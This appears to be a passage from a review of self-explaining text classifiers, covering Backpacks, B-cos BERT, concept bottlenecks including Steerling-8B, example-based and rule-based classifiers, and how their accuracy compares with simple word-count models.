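|---|---|---|---|
| good | 3.20 | −1.00 | 2.20 |
| not | −1.20 | 0.79 | −0.41 |

A word on its own gets all the weight for both senses. For "not good", the network puts all the weight for sense 1 on "not" and all the weight for sense 2 on "good", which gives −1.20 − 1.00 = −2.20. According to the explanation, "good" counted against the positive label through a sense that matters only in some contexts.

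Hewitt and colleagues' models have 16 senses per word, which don't correspond to dictionary meanings. For "science", one sense favours "fiction" and "fictional" as the next word, another "replication" and "citation", and another "experiments" and "rats". In a shorter training run, a model with one sense per word had a perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) of 38.6, compared with 26.0 for a model with 16.

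Because the weights can't be negative, a sense that favours a certain output either favours it in every text or has no effect. Changing a sense vector therefore has predictable results. Hewitt and colleagues edited the vectors of "MacBook" to associate it with HP, and the model then generated a passage about the MacBook which said that "HP has continued with its Linux-based computing strategy". They also found that words such as "nurse" and "CEO" have a sense that carries much of their association with one gender. In a limited test, shrinking that sense greatly reduced the gap between "he" and "she" in the model's predictions.

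Their largest model had about the same perplexity on web text as an ordinary transformer of the same type as its weighting network (20.1 against 20.2). It did better on a test of long-distance connections but worse on a test of English grammar (76.3% against 81.9%). It also needed more training steps and 170 million parameters instead of 124 million.

These results are for predicting the next word. Hewitt and colleagues define the design for any set of outputs, which could include labels such as "toxic", but their tests don't measure how well it classifies text.

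The transformer that calculates the weights has 124 million parameters, almost three quarters of the total. In the invented review, the sense vectors for "Iran" could be neutral about the label, and the transformer could still put more weight on "disappointed" whenever "Iran" is in the text. Every contribution in the explanation would then be correct, but "Iran" would have a contribution of zero even though it affected the decision.

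The full explanation is also too long to read easily, since a 100-word review has 1,600 sense contributions. Adding them up for each word gives a readable list, but the totals no longer have a fixed meaning, because "good" can then be positive in one review and negative in the next.

### Turning the whole network into one multiplication

B-cos models are built to explain each decision exactly, without using fixed scores. The design comes from image classification, and *B-cos LM* (Wang, Rao and colleagues, 2025) adapted it to BERT and two similar models.

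A unit in an ordinary network multiplies its input x by learned weights w and adds a bias b. A B-cos unit calculates

B-cos(x; w) = (ŵ · x) · |cos(x, ŵ)|^(B−1)

where ŵ is w rescaled to a length of 1, and cos(x, ŵ) measures how well the input's direction matches that of the weights. If B is 1, the second factor disappears and the unit is an ordinary one without a bias. If B is larger, the unit reduces its response to inputs that match poorly. Take B = 1.5, the value Wang and colleagues use, and an input of (3, 4). Weights of (0.6, 0.8) match it perfectly and give 5. Weights of (1, 0) have a cosine of 0.6, so the unit gives 3 × √0.6 = 2.32 instead of 3.

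The model can produce a strong response only if training aligns its weights with patterns in the data that are useful for the task. This should reduce the attribution given to irrelevant words.

The unit's output is still a sum of the input values, each times a multiplier. In the second case, the multipliers are √0.6 × (1, 0) = (0.775, 0), so the output is 0.775 × 3 + 0 × 4 = 2.32. The multipliers depend on the input, but they are fixed numbers once the input is known.

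The same is true of the rest of the network:

- Once attention has calculated its weights from the text, its output is a linear function of the embeddings.
- BERT's activation function multiplies each number by a factor between 0 and 1 that depends on that number.
- A connection that adds a layer's input x to its output W(x)x gives (W(x) + I)x, where I is the matrix that leaves x unchanged.

Multiplying the matrices of all the layers gives a single matrix W(x) for the whole network, and the logit is exactly W(x)x. A token's contribution is its embedding multiplied by the part of W(x) that applies to it, and the contributions add up to the logit. The product includes every path from each original token through all 12 layers, so it accounts for the mixing between words.

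This only works without bias terms. The bag-of-words classifier could keep its bias because it was one constant on a separate line of the table. In a deep network, every layer adds its own biases, and later layers multiply them by amounts that depend on the text, so a large part of the logit can belong to no word. Wang and colleagues therefore remove all the biases, including those inside attention. They also remove the tanh function from BERT's classifying layer, because its multiplier, tanh(x)/x, becomes numerically unstable when x is close to zero.

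The B-cos model starts with BERT's learned weights, loaded into the altered network, and is then trained on the classification task so that it can recover from the changes. Gao and colleagues list slower training as a typical drawback of such designs, but on film reviews the B-cos model reached its best performance in about half as many training steps as ordinary BERT.

### How faithful are B-cos explanations?

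Wang and colleagues used two tests. One is comprehensiveness, averaged over removing 10% to 90% of the tokens. In the other, a pointing test, they join two pieces of text with different labels, such as a sports story and a technology story, and ask for an explanation of each label. The score is the share of positive attribution that falls on the correct piece, so an explanation that can't tell them apart gets about 50. This test doesn't require removing any words. Higher is better in both columns for each task:

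| Explanation | Model explained | News: removal | News: pointing | IMDb: removal | IMDb: pointing | Hate speech: removal | Hate speech: pointing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B-cos | B-cos BERT | 64.22 | 87.92 | 75.33 | 70.27 | 59.66 | 77.57 |
| LIME | B-cos BERT | 57.99 | 79.30 | 70.05 | 60.03 | 40.84 | 59.14 |
| Shapley sampling | B-cos BERT | 15.90 | 52.71 | 35.95 | 52.14 | 39.60 | 65.02 |
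| LIME | Ordinary BERT | 44.95 | 80.28 | 51.45 | 60.15 | 22.64 | 57.61 |
| Shapley sampling | Ordinary BERT | 43.96 | 82.87 | 58.29 | 71.29 | 44.86 | 67.17 |

Comprehensiveness scores are comparable only between explanations of the same model. On the IMDb film reviews, the B-cos explanation scores 75.33, about 5 points above LIME on the same B-cos model (70.05). Its lead over explanations of ordinary BERT is larger, at 17 points over Shapley sampling (58.29) and 24 over LIME (51.45), but those comparisons are between different models. On hate speech, the B-cos explanation leads the best post-hoc method on the same model, gradient times input (44.93), by almost 15 points.

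The pointing test on IMDb is the exception, with Shapley sampling on ordinary BERT scoring 71.29, slightly above B-cos at 70.27. Shapley sampling used only 25 samples per text, so more computing time might have improved its scores elsewhere too.

In an experiment on the hate speech data, applying the same W(x)x calculation to ordinary BERT, while ignoring its biases, gave a comprehensiveness of only 44.92, so the calculation alone doesn't explain the gains. With B set to 1, the altered model still reached 57.19, close to the full model's 59.66, but its pointing score fell from 77.57 to 70.18. The extra pressure to match patterns therefore seems to help mostly with placing the attribution correctly. Comprehensiveness depends more on the loss function, since replacing Wang and colleagues' choice with the usual one lowered it to 49.22.

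The reported accuracy is about 1 point lower than ordinary BERT's on news and hate speech, though the more detailed figures for hate speech, 78.64% against BERT's 80.77%, show a gap closer to 2 points. On IMDb, accuracy fell from 94.06% to 89.85%, which means about 70% more mistakes. Retraining the altered network on Wikipedia before the film reviews raised accuracy to 91.75% and the pointing score to 76.66, but made training take far longer.

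The altered model can also be more biased. In the hate speech data, 49.0% of the test posts containing the word "black" are labelled as toxic. Ordinary BERT flagged 52.9% of these posts, the B-cos model 56.9%, and a version with B set to 2.5 flagged 73.5%. Wang and colleagues suggest that better explanations make such a bias easier to find and correct. They may be right, but a platform that adopted the model for its explanations would start with a more biased classifier.

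Their experiments don't include rationale models, Backpacks or any other self-explaining design, so they can't show which of these is the most faithful.

### Is an exact sum for one text useful?

The contributions from a B-cos model add up exactly to the logit, and SHAP values also add up exactly to the output. The sum doesn't determine how much each word contributes, since in "not good" the pairs −2.20 and 0, −1.20 and −1.00, and −4.40 and +2.20 all add up to −2.20. Unlike SHAP values, B-cos contributions come from the multiplications the network performed. They need no baseline for absent words, and they are the same every time the model runs on the same text.

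These contributions don't show what would happen if the text were changed, because W(x) is valid only for the text it was calculated from. In the "a dull film" example, where the one-layer classifier has no biases, the same calculation gives "a" a contribution of +0.07, but deleting the word lowers the logit by 1.42. The calculation holds the attention weights fixed, whereas deleting a word changes them.

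In practice the two may be close. Comprehensiveness measures how the classifier's output changes when words are deleted, and the B-cos contributions predicted this better than LIME on all three tasks, even though LIME is built from deletions. But comprehensiveness only tests how the contributions rank the words, so their sizes could still be wrong.

Like a rationale, an exact summary can omit the real reason for a decision. If "Iran" changes the multipliers for the other words but its own contribution is near zero, the sum is still exact and the reader won't suspect that "Iran" mattered. Here too, replacing "Iran" with "Hawaii" would reveal its effect.

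The explanation is more useful to a developer, partly because it is quick to compute. Wang and colleagues found that it took at most a ninth as long as the post-hoc methods they timed, including LIME and Shapley sampling. A developer can therefore collect a word's contributions over thousands of texts and see whether a dialect word regularly pushes comments towards "toxic". With a bag-of-words classifier, she would only have to look up the word's weight. A Backpack classifier would come close to that, because a word's sense vectors are the same in every text, but she would still have to find out when the transformer uses each one.

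## What other designs make the explanation part of the decision?

Rationale models, Backpacks and B-cos networks explain a decision through the words of the text. But someone who wants to know why a restaurant review was classified as three-star might learn more from "good food, little choice" than from a list of scored words. Other classifiers base their decisions on concepts such as "good food", on similar texts from the training data, or on rules in plain language. Each makes one step of the decision easy to follow, but a large network still computes the inputs to that step.

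### Deciding through named concepts

A concept bottleneck is a layer of named concepts that all of a model's information about a text must pass through before the output. The network scores each concept, and a simple model, usually a weighted sum, turns the scores into a label. A person can correct a wrong score and see how the decision changes. Researchers built the first concept bottlenecks for images in 2020, using concepts that experts chose by hand.

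In *Interpretable-by-Design Text Understanding with Iteratively Generated Concept Bottleneck*, Ludan, Lyu and colleagues (2023) let GPT-4 choose the concepts. Their Text Bottleneck Model starts with none. The program repeatedly shows GPT-4 training texts that the current model gets wrong, prompts it for a concept that would tell them apart, and keeps the concept if predictions improve enough. In one example, a three-star review praises a restaurant's food and atmosphere but complains about the limited menu, while a five-star review praises all three. A model with only the concepts "food quality" and "atmosphere" has to give both reviews the same rating, so it needs a third concept, "menu variety".

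GPT-4 also measures the concepts. It answers a fixed question about each one and quotes a supporting passage. The program converts the answer to +1 or −1, or to 0 if the text is unclear or doesn't mention the subject. With weights made up for the purpose, the two ratings could come out like this:

| Concept | Weight | Three-star review | Five-star review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food quality | 0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 |
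| Atmosphere | 0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 |
| Menu variety | 1.0 | −1.0 | +1.0 |
| (base value) | | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| **Rating** | | **3.0** | **5.0** |

The weights explain the model in general and each column explains one rating, as in the classifier that adds up word weights. The list of concepts also stays short, because a finished model has at most 30.

On three sentiment tasks, the model labelled 89.6% of texts correctly on average, nearly as many as a fine-tuned GPT-3.5 (90.0%). On six other tasks, such as sorting patents, it averaged 74.5%, compared with 82.3% for GPT-3.5. It did particularly badly on fake news, possibly because GPT-4 often scored the concepts differently from people. GPT-4 gave the same answer as people 89% of the time for a typical concept in restaurant reviews, but only 55% of the time for a typical fake-news concept. One of the fake-news concepts was "Fact Checking", which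 GPT-4 had to assess without any outside source.

The explanation is exact from the concept scores onward, but it doesn't cover how GPT-4 arrived at those scores. A reader can see that "menu variety" lowered the restaurant's rating by two stars compared with the other review, but has to trust the −1 score or check it against the quoted passage.

Asking GPT-4 about every concept in every text is also expensive. *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models* (Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues, 2024) uses a language model only to list concepts for each label. A second, smaller model scores each training text by its similarity to the wording of each concept. A network built on RoBERTa then learns to reproduce those scores, and a weighted sum with few non-zero weights produces the label. With 208 to 476 concepts per task, the method scored within 0.6 percentage points of an ordinary fine-tuned RoBERTa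 on all four datasets, and slightly better on two. *Adaptive Concept Discovery for Interpretable Few-Shot Text Classification* (Zheng, Liu and Chen, 2026), which addresses tasks with only a few labelled examples, trains no such network and classifies by the similarity between text and concepts.

None of this shows which words determined a concept's score. *Connecting Concept Layers and Rationales to Enhance Language Model Interpretability* (Bailleux, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2025) addresses this with a model that first selects a passage, then converts it into concepts and classifies from those concepts. However, the numbers representing the selected words come from a transformer that has read the whole text, so they can contain information from the words left out. An optional connection also lets the classifier use the transformer's output directly, which defeats the bottleneck's purpose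 of making the decision depend only on the concepts.

### Concept leakage

A concept's number can carry information that its name doesn't describe, which researchers call concept leakage. Madsen and colleagues, at the company Guide Labs, give the example of a number named "sports" that also encodes gender. A reader can still use the explanation to predict correctly how changing the number will affect the output, but the name is misleading about what the number stands for.

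Leakage happens because training rewards correct labels. If useful information has no concept of its own, the network can predict labels more accurately by encoding that information in the numbers for other concepts. Suppose a hiring classifier has two similar concepts, "team sports" with a weight of 10 and "athletics" with a weight of −10. The network gives them 0.9 and 0.8 for men who play sport, and 0.8 and 0.9 for women who do. Together, the two concepts add 9 − 8 = 1 point to the men's scores and 8 − 9 = −1 point to the women's. Each number is a reasonable strength for its concept, and the explanation doesn't mention gender. An employer could find the problem by changing only the applicant's gender in a resume and checking whether the sports numbers change.

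There is direct evidence of a cruder form of leakage, in which a concept restates the task, as "overall opinion of the film" would in a classifier of film reviews. Three of the researchers behind the Text Bottleneck Model reviewed its concepts on six datasets and judged that 15% leaked the label in this way and 25% were redundant. Redundant concepts make an explanation longer, and the sports example shows that they can also hide information in the difference between two numbers. The model's coarse scores of −1, 0 and +1 leave less room to hide information than the finely graded numbers of most concept bottlenecks.

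Sun and colleagues may have built leakage into their training. Because similarity scores are often wrong, they correct the scores using the known labels of the training texts. They set a concept's score to zero if it comes from the list for one label and the text has another. For example, if the review "a great cast and a dull plot" is labelled negative, the concept "strong performances" would get a zero because it comes from the list for positive reviews, even though the review praises the cast. The network learns to give "strong performances" a high number only if it predicts that the whole review is positive.

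This correction raised accuracy by about 3.5 points on average. The gain is real, since the program isn't given the labels of the test texts, but part of it may come from concept numbers that now contain a guess at the label. One of the paper's human tests probably wouldn't detect this, because it asked people whether a concept's name fits the texts that activate it most. The texts that most strongly activate "strong performances" would still be positive reviews that praise the acting.

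Researchers have proposed several repairs:

- **Train the concepts separately.** If the part of the network that measures concepts never learns from the final labels, it has no reason to smuggle in information about them. This requires concept labels for the training texts, and the correction step just described would contaminate those labels.
- **Add the missing concepts.** Bhan, Choho and colleagues (2025) use a small language model to keep adding important, identifiable concepts until the set is complete. Information that has its own concept doesn't need to hide in another. But a developer can't know in advance every useful fact about a text.
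- **Give the rest its own path.** Gao and colleagues describe hybrid models in which unnamed numbers carry whatever the concepts can't express. Some versions also train this path to contain nothing that the concepts already cover. The explanation then admits that part of the decision has no name, and if that part is large, the named concepts don't explain much.
- **Filter the concepts.** Ludan and colleagues suggest removing concepts that restate the label. This should catch "overall opinion of the film" but not a misused "team sports".

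### Steerling-8B and its five conditions

Steerling-8B, which Guide Labs described in August 2026, is the largest attempt so far to build a concept layer into a language model. It has 8 billion parameters and over 33,000 named concepts. The reported results come from Guide Labs' own employees.

Steerling-8B generates text by choosing each token from about 100,000 options. If a prompt asks whether a review is positive or negative, that choice classifies the review.

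Madsen and colleagues list five conditions that a model must meet to count as inherently interpretable:

| Condition | What it requires | What Steerling-8B relies on |
|---|---|---|
| Nativeness | The parts named in the explanation help compute the output | A concept layer just before the output |
| Agreement | The explanation predicts how much a change will alter the output | Concept contributions that add up to the logit |
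| Validity | Training has prepared the model for changes of that kind | Masked text, and practice with altered concepts |
| Interpretation | The descriptions that people read match what the parts encode | Concept labels for the training text |
| Coverage | The explained parts account for a stated share of the output, and the explanation reports the rest | Training that discourages use of the unexplained part |

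An explanation agrees with the model if |Δ − Δ̂| does not exceed a tolerance chosen beforehand, where Δ̂ is the predicted effect of a change on the logit and Δ is the actual effect. A model meets the conditions only for a particular type of explanation and a particular type of change. Madsen and colleagues state that they don't claim people can understand the entire network.

Removing words can leave a classifier with an input unlike anything in its training, and training on masked text addresses this problem. Steerling-8B is trained to restore masked tokens, with anything from a few to nearly all of them hidden, so masks are a normal part of its input and mark positions that contain no information. To score a word in the prompt, the program moves from the mask's embedding to the word's embedding in small steps and adds up the gradients along the way. Madsen and colleagues say that this whole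 path resembles the model's training inputs. However, a token in training is either masked or not, so the embeddings in between don't occur there. Masking the word and measuring the change in the logit would avoid using these intermediate embeddings.

To create the concepts, the researchers had a language model put short tags on 44 million passages. A program then grouped the tags, discarded incoherent groups and merged similar ones, which left about 33,600 concepts for what a passage is about. The researchers added short fixed lists of other labels, including about 80 for tone and 38 for references to demographic groups, bringing the total to 33,732. Another model then applied these labels to the whole training text, about 11 billion passages.

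### Splitting a logit into concepts

Steerling-8B's transformer ends in a list of numbers for each position. The concept layer splits this list into named concepts, unnamed concepts and a residual, which is whatever the concepts leave over. The logit of an output token splits in the same way:

logit = Σ kᵢ (Kᵢ · w) + Σ uⱼ (Uⱼ · w) + ε · w

Here kᵢ is the strength of named concept i, between 0 and 1, and Kᵢ is the list of numbers that represents it. The u and U terms are the equivalents for unnamed concepts, ε is the residual, and w contains the weights of the output token. The model has three times as many unnamed concepts as named ones, but the finished version uses at most 32 named and 128 unnamed concepts at each position.

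Suppose the model has to complete a sentence about "a great cast and a dull plot" with "positive" or "negative". With invented numbers, the logit of "negative" might be:

| Part | Strength | Effect at full strength | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boredom | 0.9 | 2.0 | 1.80 |
| Praise for actors | 0.8 | −1.0 | −0.80 |
| Film reviews | 1.0 | 0.3 | 0.30 |
| Unnamed concept | 0.5 | 1.2 | 0.60 |
| Residual | | | 0.30 |
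| **Logit of "negative"** | | | **2.20** |

A complete explanation would also need a table for "positive", because the model compares the two logits. Setting "boredom" to zero and leaving the rest of the concept layer unchanged lowers the "negative" logit by exactly 1.80, to 0.40. Deleting the word "dull" could change it by a different amount, because the transformer would recalculate every strength in the table.

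The parts would add up to 2.20 even if the concepts were nonsense, because the residual is defined as whatever the concepts leave over. Anyone who edits "boredom" also has to hold the residual at 0.30, because recalculating it would add 1.80 and cancel the edit. Madsen and colleagues acknowledge that a model could rely on the residual so heavily that the split would be "algebraically exact but practically vacuous". To push the model to use the concepts, they randomly switch off parts of the residual during training. Removing the residual altogether hurt performance too much.

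Coverage, the share of the total contribution that comes from concepts, shows how well this worked. In the table, the named concepts contribute 1.30, the unnamed one 0.60 and the residual 0.30, so coverage is 1.90 / 2.20, or 86%. Steerling-8B averages 88%, and 89% after instruction tuning, the extra training that teaches a model to follow requests. But coverage counts unnamed concepts as explained, and the named ones account for only 59% in the example.

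### Do the concepts mean what their names suggest?

Guide Labs tested whether people recognise the concepts. Nine people saw word lists for 100 concepts in all, each list showing the words most typical of the passages labelled with that concept. They found a recognisable idea in 55% of their responses and judged the list incoherent or noisy in 17%. In a second test, people rated how well names for 34 concepts fitted such lists. The machine-written names averaged 3.98 out of 5, and names written by other people averaged 3.50.

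These tests support the names as descriptions of the labelled passages, but leakage concerns the numbers inside the model. In the closest check on those numbers, a language model compared each concept's name with the output tokens that the concept favours most, and gave an average score of about 3.8 out of 5. A "sports" concept that favours "match" and "goal" would score well even if its number also carried information about gender.

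To limit leakage, training at first replaces the model's own concept strengths with the labelled ones, so that learning to predict text can't distort them. The share replaced fell to half during the main training and then gradually to zero, because the finished model has to work without labels. A separate part of the training still trains the strengths to match the labels, but replacement was the strongest protection. A measure of overlap between the named and unnamed concepts, for which lower is better, rose from 1.55 to 2.86 during instruction tuning. Overlap isn't the same as leakage, but it makes it harder to tell how much of a decision the named concepts explain.

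Editing the concepts didn't work reliably at first either. When the researchers added a concept's direction to the transformer's internal numbers, about a third of the less frequent concepts never became active, however strong the addition. They attributed this to the fact that the model had not been trained with such additions, which would violate the validity condition. They then trained it with them in four short phases. In a comparison run, this barely changed how strongly the chosen concept appeared in the generated text (from 1.21 to 1.24 out of 2), but the text became more fluent (from 0.99 to 1.14). So adding a concept layer doesn't guarantee a reliable way to change what a model does.

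### Does a concept layer still work in a large model?

Guide Labs trained smaller language models with and without the concept layer, across a thousandfold range of computing power. Madsen and colleagues conclude that the layer lowers performance by a small amount that stays constant as scale increases. Four measures of interpretability, including coverage, improved as models grew.

The smallest models are an unreliable basis for this trend. The concept layer makes up about 89% of the parameters in a model with a 10-million-parameter transformer but only 4% in Steerling-8B. Madsen and colleagues point out that this makes the smallest concept models look worse than they should, and so exaggerates how fast such models improve. Their more careful formula still predicted a loss (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) of 2.61 for Steerling-8B, close to the measured 2.72.

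Before instruction tuning, Steerling-8B averaged 51.6% on seven benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics, within about 10% of the average for open models of similar size trained with 2 to 16 times as much computing power. The gap was wider after instruction tuning, when Steerling-8B averaged 33.6% on six benchmarks and five similar models averaged 45.4%. These comparisons can't isolate how much the concept layer lowers performance, because the other models also differ in their training data and design.

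The layer is a small part of the network. A moderator who sees that "boredom" had a strength of 0.9 knows how that number affected the output, but the transformer that produced the number is as hard to follow as any other.

### Deciding by similar examples

Some classifiers explain a decision by showing training texts. Su, Li and Lease (2023), in *Wrapper Boxes*, train a neural network as usual, then replace its last step with a simple method. The network converts each training text and each new text into a list of numbers. With the nearest-neighbour method, the classifier finds the training texts whose lists are closest to the new text's list and picks their most common label. Su and colleagues also tried decision trees and clusters.

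For example, suppose a comment quotes an insult to complain about it. Of the five nearest training comments, three are toxic and two are harmless, so the classifier labels the new comment toxic. A moderator who reads all five can see that the three toxic ones use the insult against somebody, which gives her a good reason to overrule the decision. But she needs to see all five. If the program showed her only the nearest two and both were harmless, the explanation would contradict the label.

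In tests on toxic speech and pairs of sentences, the simple methods were mostly about as accurate as the networks they replaced. Depending on the dataset, 12% to 27% of the comparisons showed a statistically significant difference, sometimes in favour of the simple method. The researchers could also look for training texts whose removal would reverse a decision, which lets people challenge a label by disputing the examples behind it.

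Su and colleagues state that the explanation applies to the new classifier and not to the original network, which may assign different labels. The explanation also doesn't show why the network placed two texts close together. The nearest comments could share an insult, a topic or a dialect with the new one, and the distances don't show which of these made them close. This kind of explanation also can't be given when the stored texts are private, as when a hospital would have to show one patient another patient's notes.

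### Rules in plain language

A rule can be easier to apply to new cases than a set of examples. *Structured Prompt Optimization Advances Globally and Locally Interpretable Learning from Complex Text* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses a large language model to write a rulebook from labelled texts. The model adds an exception when a rule applies to a text it should not cover, and writes a new rule when no rule applies and the default label is wrong. A search then selects the small set of rules that works best on separate texts.

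Each rule has a label and either applies to a text or doesn't. If rules for different labels apply, a fixed order of priority determines the label, and if none applies, the text gets the default label. Rudin's four-line model for predicting arrests chains its rules together with "otherwise", so each one depends on those before it. Here a doctor can check or change one rule without rereading the rest, because whether it applies doesn't depend on them.

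One rule for predicting whether patients will return to hospital covers cancer patients who go home while their disease is unstable or under intensive treatment. It makes an exception for stable patients who have not started treatment and have no new complications. In one test case, a stable patient with liver spots that might be cancer went home to wait for biopsy results. Without the rulebook, the language model predicted that the patient would return to hospital. The finished system, EXTC, correctly predicted that the patient would not return and gave a reason that matched the exception.

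But the small model that makes this decision in EXTC receives only the patient's text, not the rulebook. The rulebook raised the average F1 across labels on the hospital task from 0.517 to 0.597 when a large language model applied it. The small model then learned from the large model's written reasoning and scored 0.620, which rose to 0.652 after further training on its own attempts. A doctor could delete the cancer rule without changing any predictions, so the rulebook describes the system that taught the small model and fails the test that Gao and colleagues propose for a built-in explanation.

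The version that scored 0.597 comes closer to explanation by design, because changing a rule can change its decisions. But it still uses a language model to determine whether a patient counts as "stable", and the rulebook doesn't show how that determination is made.

### Why a written reason is not enough

The small model's written reasons don't fill this gap. A language model may use a reason it writes before its label, but nothing in ordinary training forces the label to depend on that reason. In the loan experiment described earlier, the models wrote about debt when a change of religion had flipped the decision. Madsen and colleagues point out that a model may reach a correct answer in a completely different way from the one it wrote down. A written reason is still useful because it suggests what to test. A doctor who reads that a patient is low-risk because "no treatment has started"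 can change that fact in the notes and run the model again. If the prediction stays the same, it did not depend on that fact alone.

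## How much accuracy does explanation by design cost on text?

Rudin's policy covers high-stakes decisions in general, but her claim about accuracy is narrower. She writes that with structured data and meaningful features (tables in which every column means something, such as a person's age), there is often no significant difference in performance between complex classifiers, such as deep neural networks and random forests, and much simpler ones, such as logistic regression and short lists of rules. With pictures and sound, which computers store as raw pixels and sound files, she says the choice of algorithm does affect performance. She doesn't say whether text belongs with tables or with pictures and sound.

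Her main examples are both tables. The short rule list for predicting arrests had about the same error rates as COMPAS on data from Broward County, Florida. The algorithm behind the list, CORELS, minimises

share of training cases misclassified + λ · (number of rules)

With λ = 0.01, a rule has to correct at least 1% of the training cases to be included. CORELS found the best possible list by this formula in under a minute. But COMPAS is a weak baseline, because experts designed it by hand and a learning algorithm might have done better. Rudin cites other studies of reoffending in which standard machine learning did about as well as interpretable models. The 2018 FICO credit challenge is a fairer comparison, and an additive model performed as well as the black boxes in it. Rudin gives no accuracy percentages for either case.

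### Why a simple model might be just as accurate

Rudin explains these results with the Rashomon set, named after the Kurosawa film in which four people describe the same crime differently. It contains every model of a chosen family whose error on the training data is close to the lowest achievable:

Rashomon set = { f : error(f) ≤ lowest error + θ }

With θ = 0.01, the set includes any model within one percentage point of the best. A finite dataset can't identify a single best model, so the set may be large. Rudin argues that if the set is large and its models make different predictions, it probably includes a simple one. An accurate interpretable model would then often exist, even if it is hard to find.

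The word "probably" is an empirical bet, since a large set could consist entirely of complicated models.

Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, worked out when a set of simple models is likely to include an accurate one. One of their theorems treats the simple models as a random sample of the complex ones. If 1% of 100,000 complex models are good, the chance that a random sample of 526 contains none of the good ones is about 0.99⁵²⁶, or 0.5%. They acknowledge that real simple models are not a random sample. A more realistic theorem requires that every good complex model has a simple model close to it, and that small changes to a model cause only small changes in its error. Most of these conditions are hard to check in practice.

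They also tested the idea on 38 tabular datasets, mostly with 15 to 25 features. They estimated how common good models were by sampling decision trees, and compared five algorithms, from logistic regression to random forests. On the datasets with the largest Rashomon sets, where good trees were most common, the five algorithms scored within about five points of each other. This supports the idea for tabular data, although many of the gaps that people argue about in text classification are smaller than five points. Similar scores are weaker evidence that good models are common, because the algorithms also did equally well on some datasets where good trees were rare.

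Semenova, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise*, trace large Rashomon sets to randomness in the labels. If a model is wrong 5% of the time, flipping a random 20% of the labels raises its measured error to 23% and the variance of its error on a single case from about 0.05 to 0.18. Complex models then tend to do noticeably worse on new data than on training data, so analysts switch to a simpler family, in which a larger share of the models is good.

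### Does the argument apply to text?

In *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, Rudin concedes that enormously complex neural networks dominate language processing. She calls language a "non-noisy" problem, one where the input determines the answer, as in recognising a chair in a photograph.

The concession may be too broad, because how noisy a label is depends on what it records. A newsgroup post comes from a known newsgroup, but whether a patient returns to hospital depends partly on what happens after the doctor writes the note. Rudin's electrical-grid project, in which no algorithm did much better than the others, also used text, in the form of typed repair tickets. Among text tasks, her premise probably best fits predicting people's futures from notes or resumes.

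Classes that lie far apart also tend to produce a large Rashomon set, according to *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024). Topics often lie far apart. For example, articles about shipping and articles about interest rates use such different words that many sets of word weights can separate them.

Neither condition helps if the simple family of models can't express the pattern. As with the toy classifier, no sum of word weights can label "good", "not good", "bad" and "not bad" all correctly. The best such model gets three of the four right, however much data it is trained on.

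### Word counts against transformers

The survey *Are We Really Making Much Progress in Text Classification?* (Scherp, Diera and colleagues, 2022, since updated to cover methods up to May 2026) compared many classifiers on the same training and test texts. In the table, the simple model is a linear support vector machine (SVM) with one TF-IDF feature per word, and the complex model is DeBERTa, a transformer related to BERT, fine-tuned on each task. The figures are the percentages of test texts each model labelled correctly.

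| Task | Average length | SVM | DeBERTa | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News, 8 topics | 119 | 97.5 | 98.3 | 0.8 |
| News, 52 topics | 126 | 94.7 | 97.1 | 2.4 |
| Posts, 20 newsgroups | 551 | 83.4 | 87.6 | 4.2 |
| Medical abstracts, 23 diseases | 285 | 67.4 | 75.9 | 8.5 |
| Film-review sentences, positive or negative | 25 | 76.4 | 90.0 | 13.6 |

The accuracy gap on the eight news topics is about 18 of the 2,189 test articles. On the film-review sentences, the SVM makes more than twice as many mistakes as DeBERTa.

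Negation, irony and context are obvious possible causes of the low accuracy on the film-review sentences. An SVM with features for three-word sequences scored only 77.4% on these sentences, even though it could learn phrases such as "not very good". Most such phrases are probably too rare in about 7,000 training sentences to get reliable weights. The sentences are also short, so one misleading word counts for more. The survey has no dataset built around negation or irony, and its results can't separate these causes.

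Topic labelling can also be hard for models that use word counts, as the medical abstracts show. The SVM has to learn a weight for each medical term from only 3,357 training abstracts, while DeBERTa has already learned from other text which words have related meanings.

Newer comparisons mostly find modest gaps. *Baszta* (2026) describes a Polish safety classifier with a macro-F1 (the F1 averaged over the labels) of 0.911, compared with 0.868 for logistic regression on TF-IDF features. On a separate dataset the scores fell to 0.496 and 0.462, drops about ten times as large as the original gap between the two models. In *A Channel-Boosted Multi-Agent System with Iterative Consultation for Document Sensitivity Classification* (2026), an SVM that flags sensitive documents had an F1 of 87.0%, below BERT's 89.3% but above RoBERTa's 86.5%.

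Simple models can even be more accurate than transformers, although *Sirius-Tiamat* (2026) is weak evidence for this. TF-IDF classifiers averaged 89.9% accuracy over six tasks, compared with 84.2% for a fine-tuned transformer. But each TF-IDF classifier was trained on examples of its own task, while the transformer was trained on one general set that had no examples for one of the tasks.

### Word counts against large language models

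Large language models can classify text zero-shot, meaning without labelled examples. Vajjala and Shimangaud (2025), in *Text Classification in the LLM Era*, compared this with trained classifiers on 32 datasets in eight languages. Zero-shot classification did well on sentiment, but other approaches beat it on the remaining tasks. Similarly, in *State of the Art in Text Classification for South Slavic Languages* (2025), most language models matched or beat a fine-tuned BERT-like model on sentiment, but fine-tuned models beat most of them on topic and genre, where the labels follow specific guidelines.

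Public administration is a harder test because labelled texts are scarce. *Comparing energy consumption and accuracy in text classification inference* (Zschache and Hartwig, 2025) compares models that sorted public comments on where Germany should store nuclear waste into 14 categories, with only 189 comments for training. Zero-shot language models were no more accurate than traditional classifiers and used far more energy. But some of the traditional classifiers used sentence embeddings, so not all were interpretable.

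Fine-tuning a language model narrows its disadvantage. Kanatov, Bayan and Boranbayev (2026), in *Bug Severity Classification with Fine-Tuned Open LLMs*, had models rate software bug reports as critical, major, minor or trivial:

| Model | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|
| Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5, zero-shot | 0.305–0.321 |
| Six TF-IDF classifiers | 0.430–0.489 |
| Qwen 2.5, fine-tuned | 0.485 |
| CodeBERT, a small transformer | 0.518 |
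| Llama 3, fine-tuned | 0.526 |

The best TF-IDF classifier scored within 0.037 of the best language model. The true gap may be somewhat larger, because 8% of the test reports duplicated training reports. Removing these duplicates lowered the TF-IDF scores by up to 0.031 but hardly changed the language models' scores.

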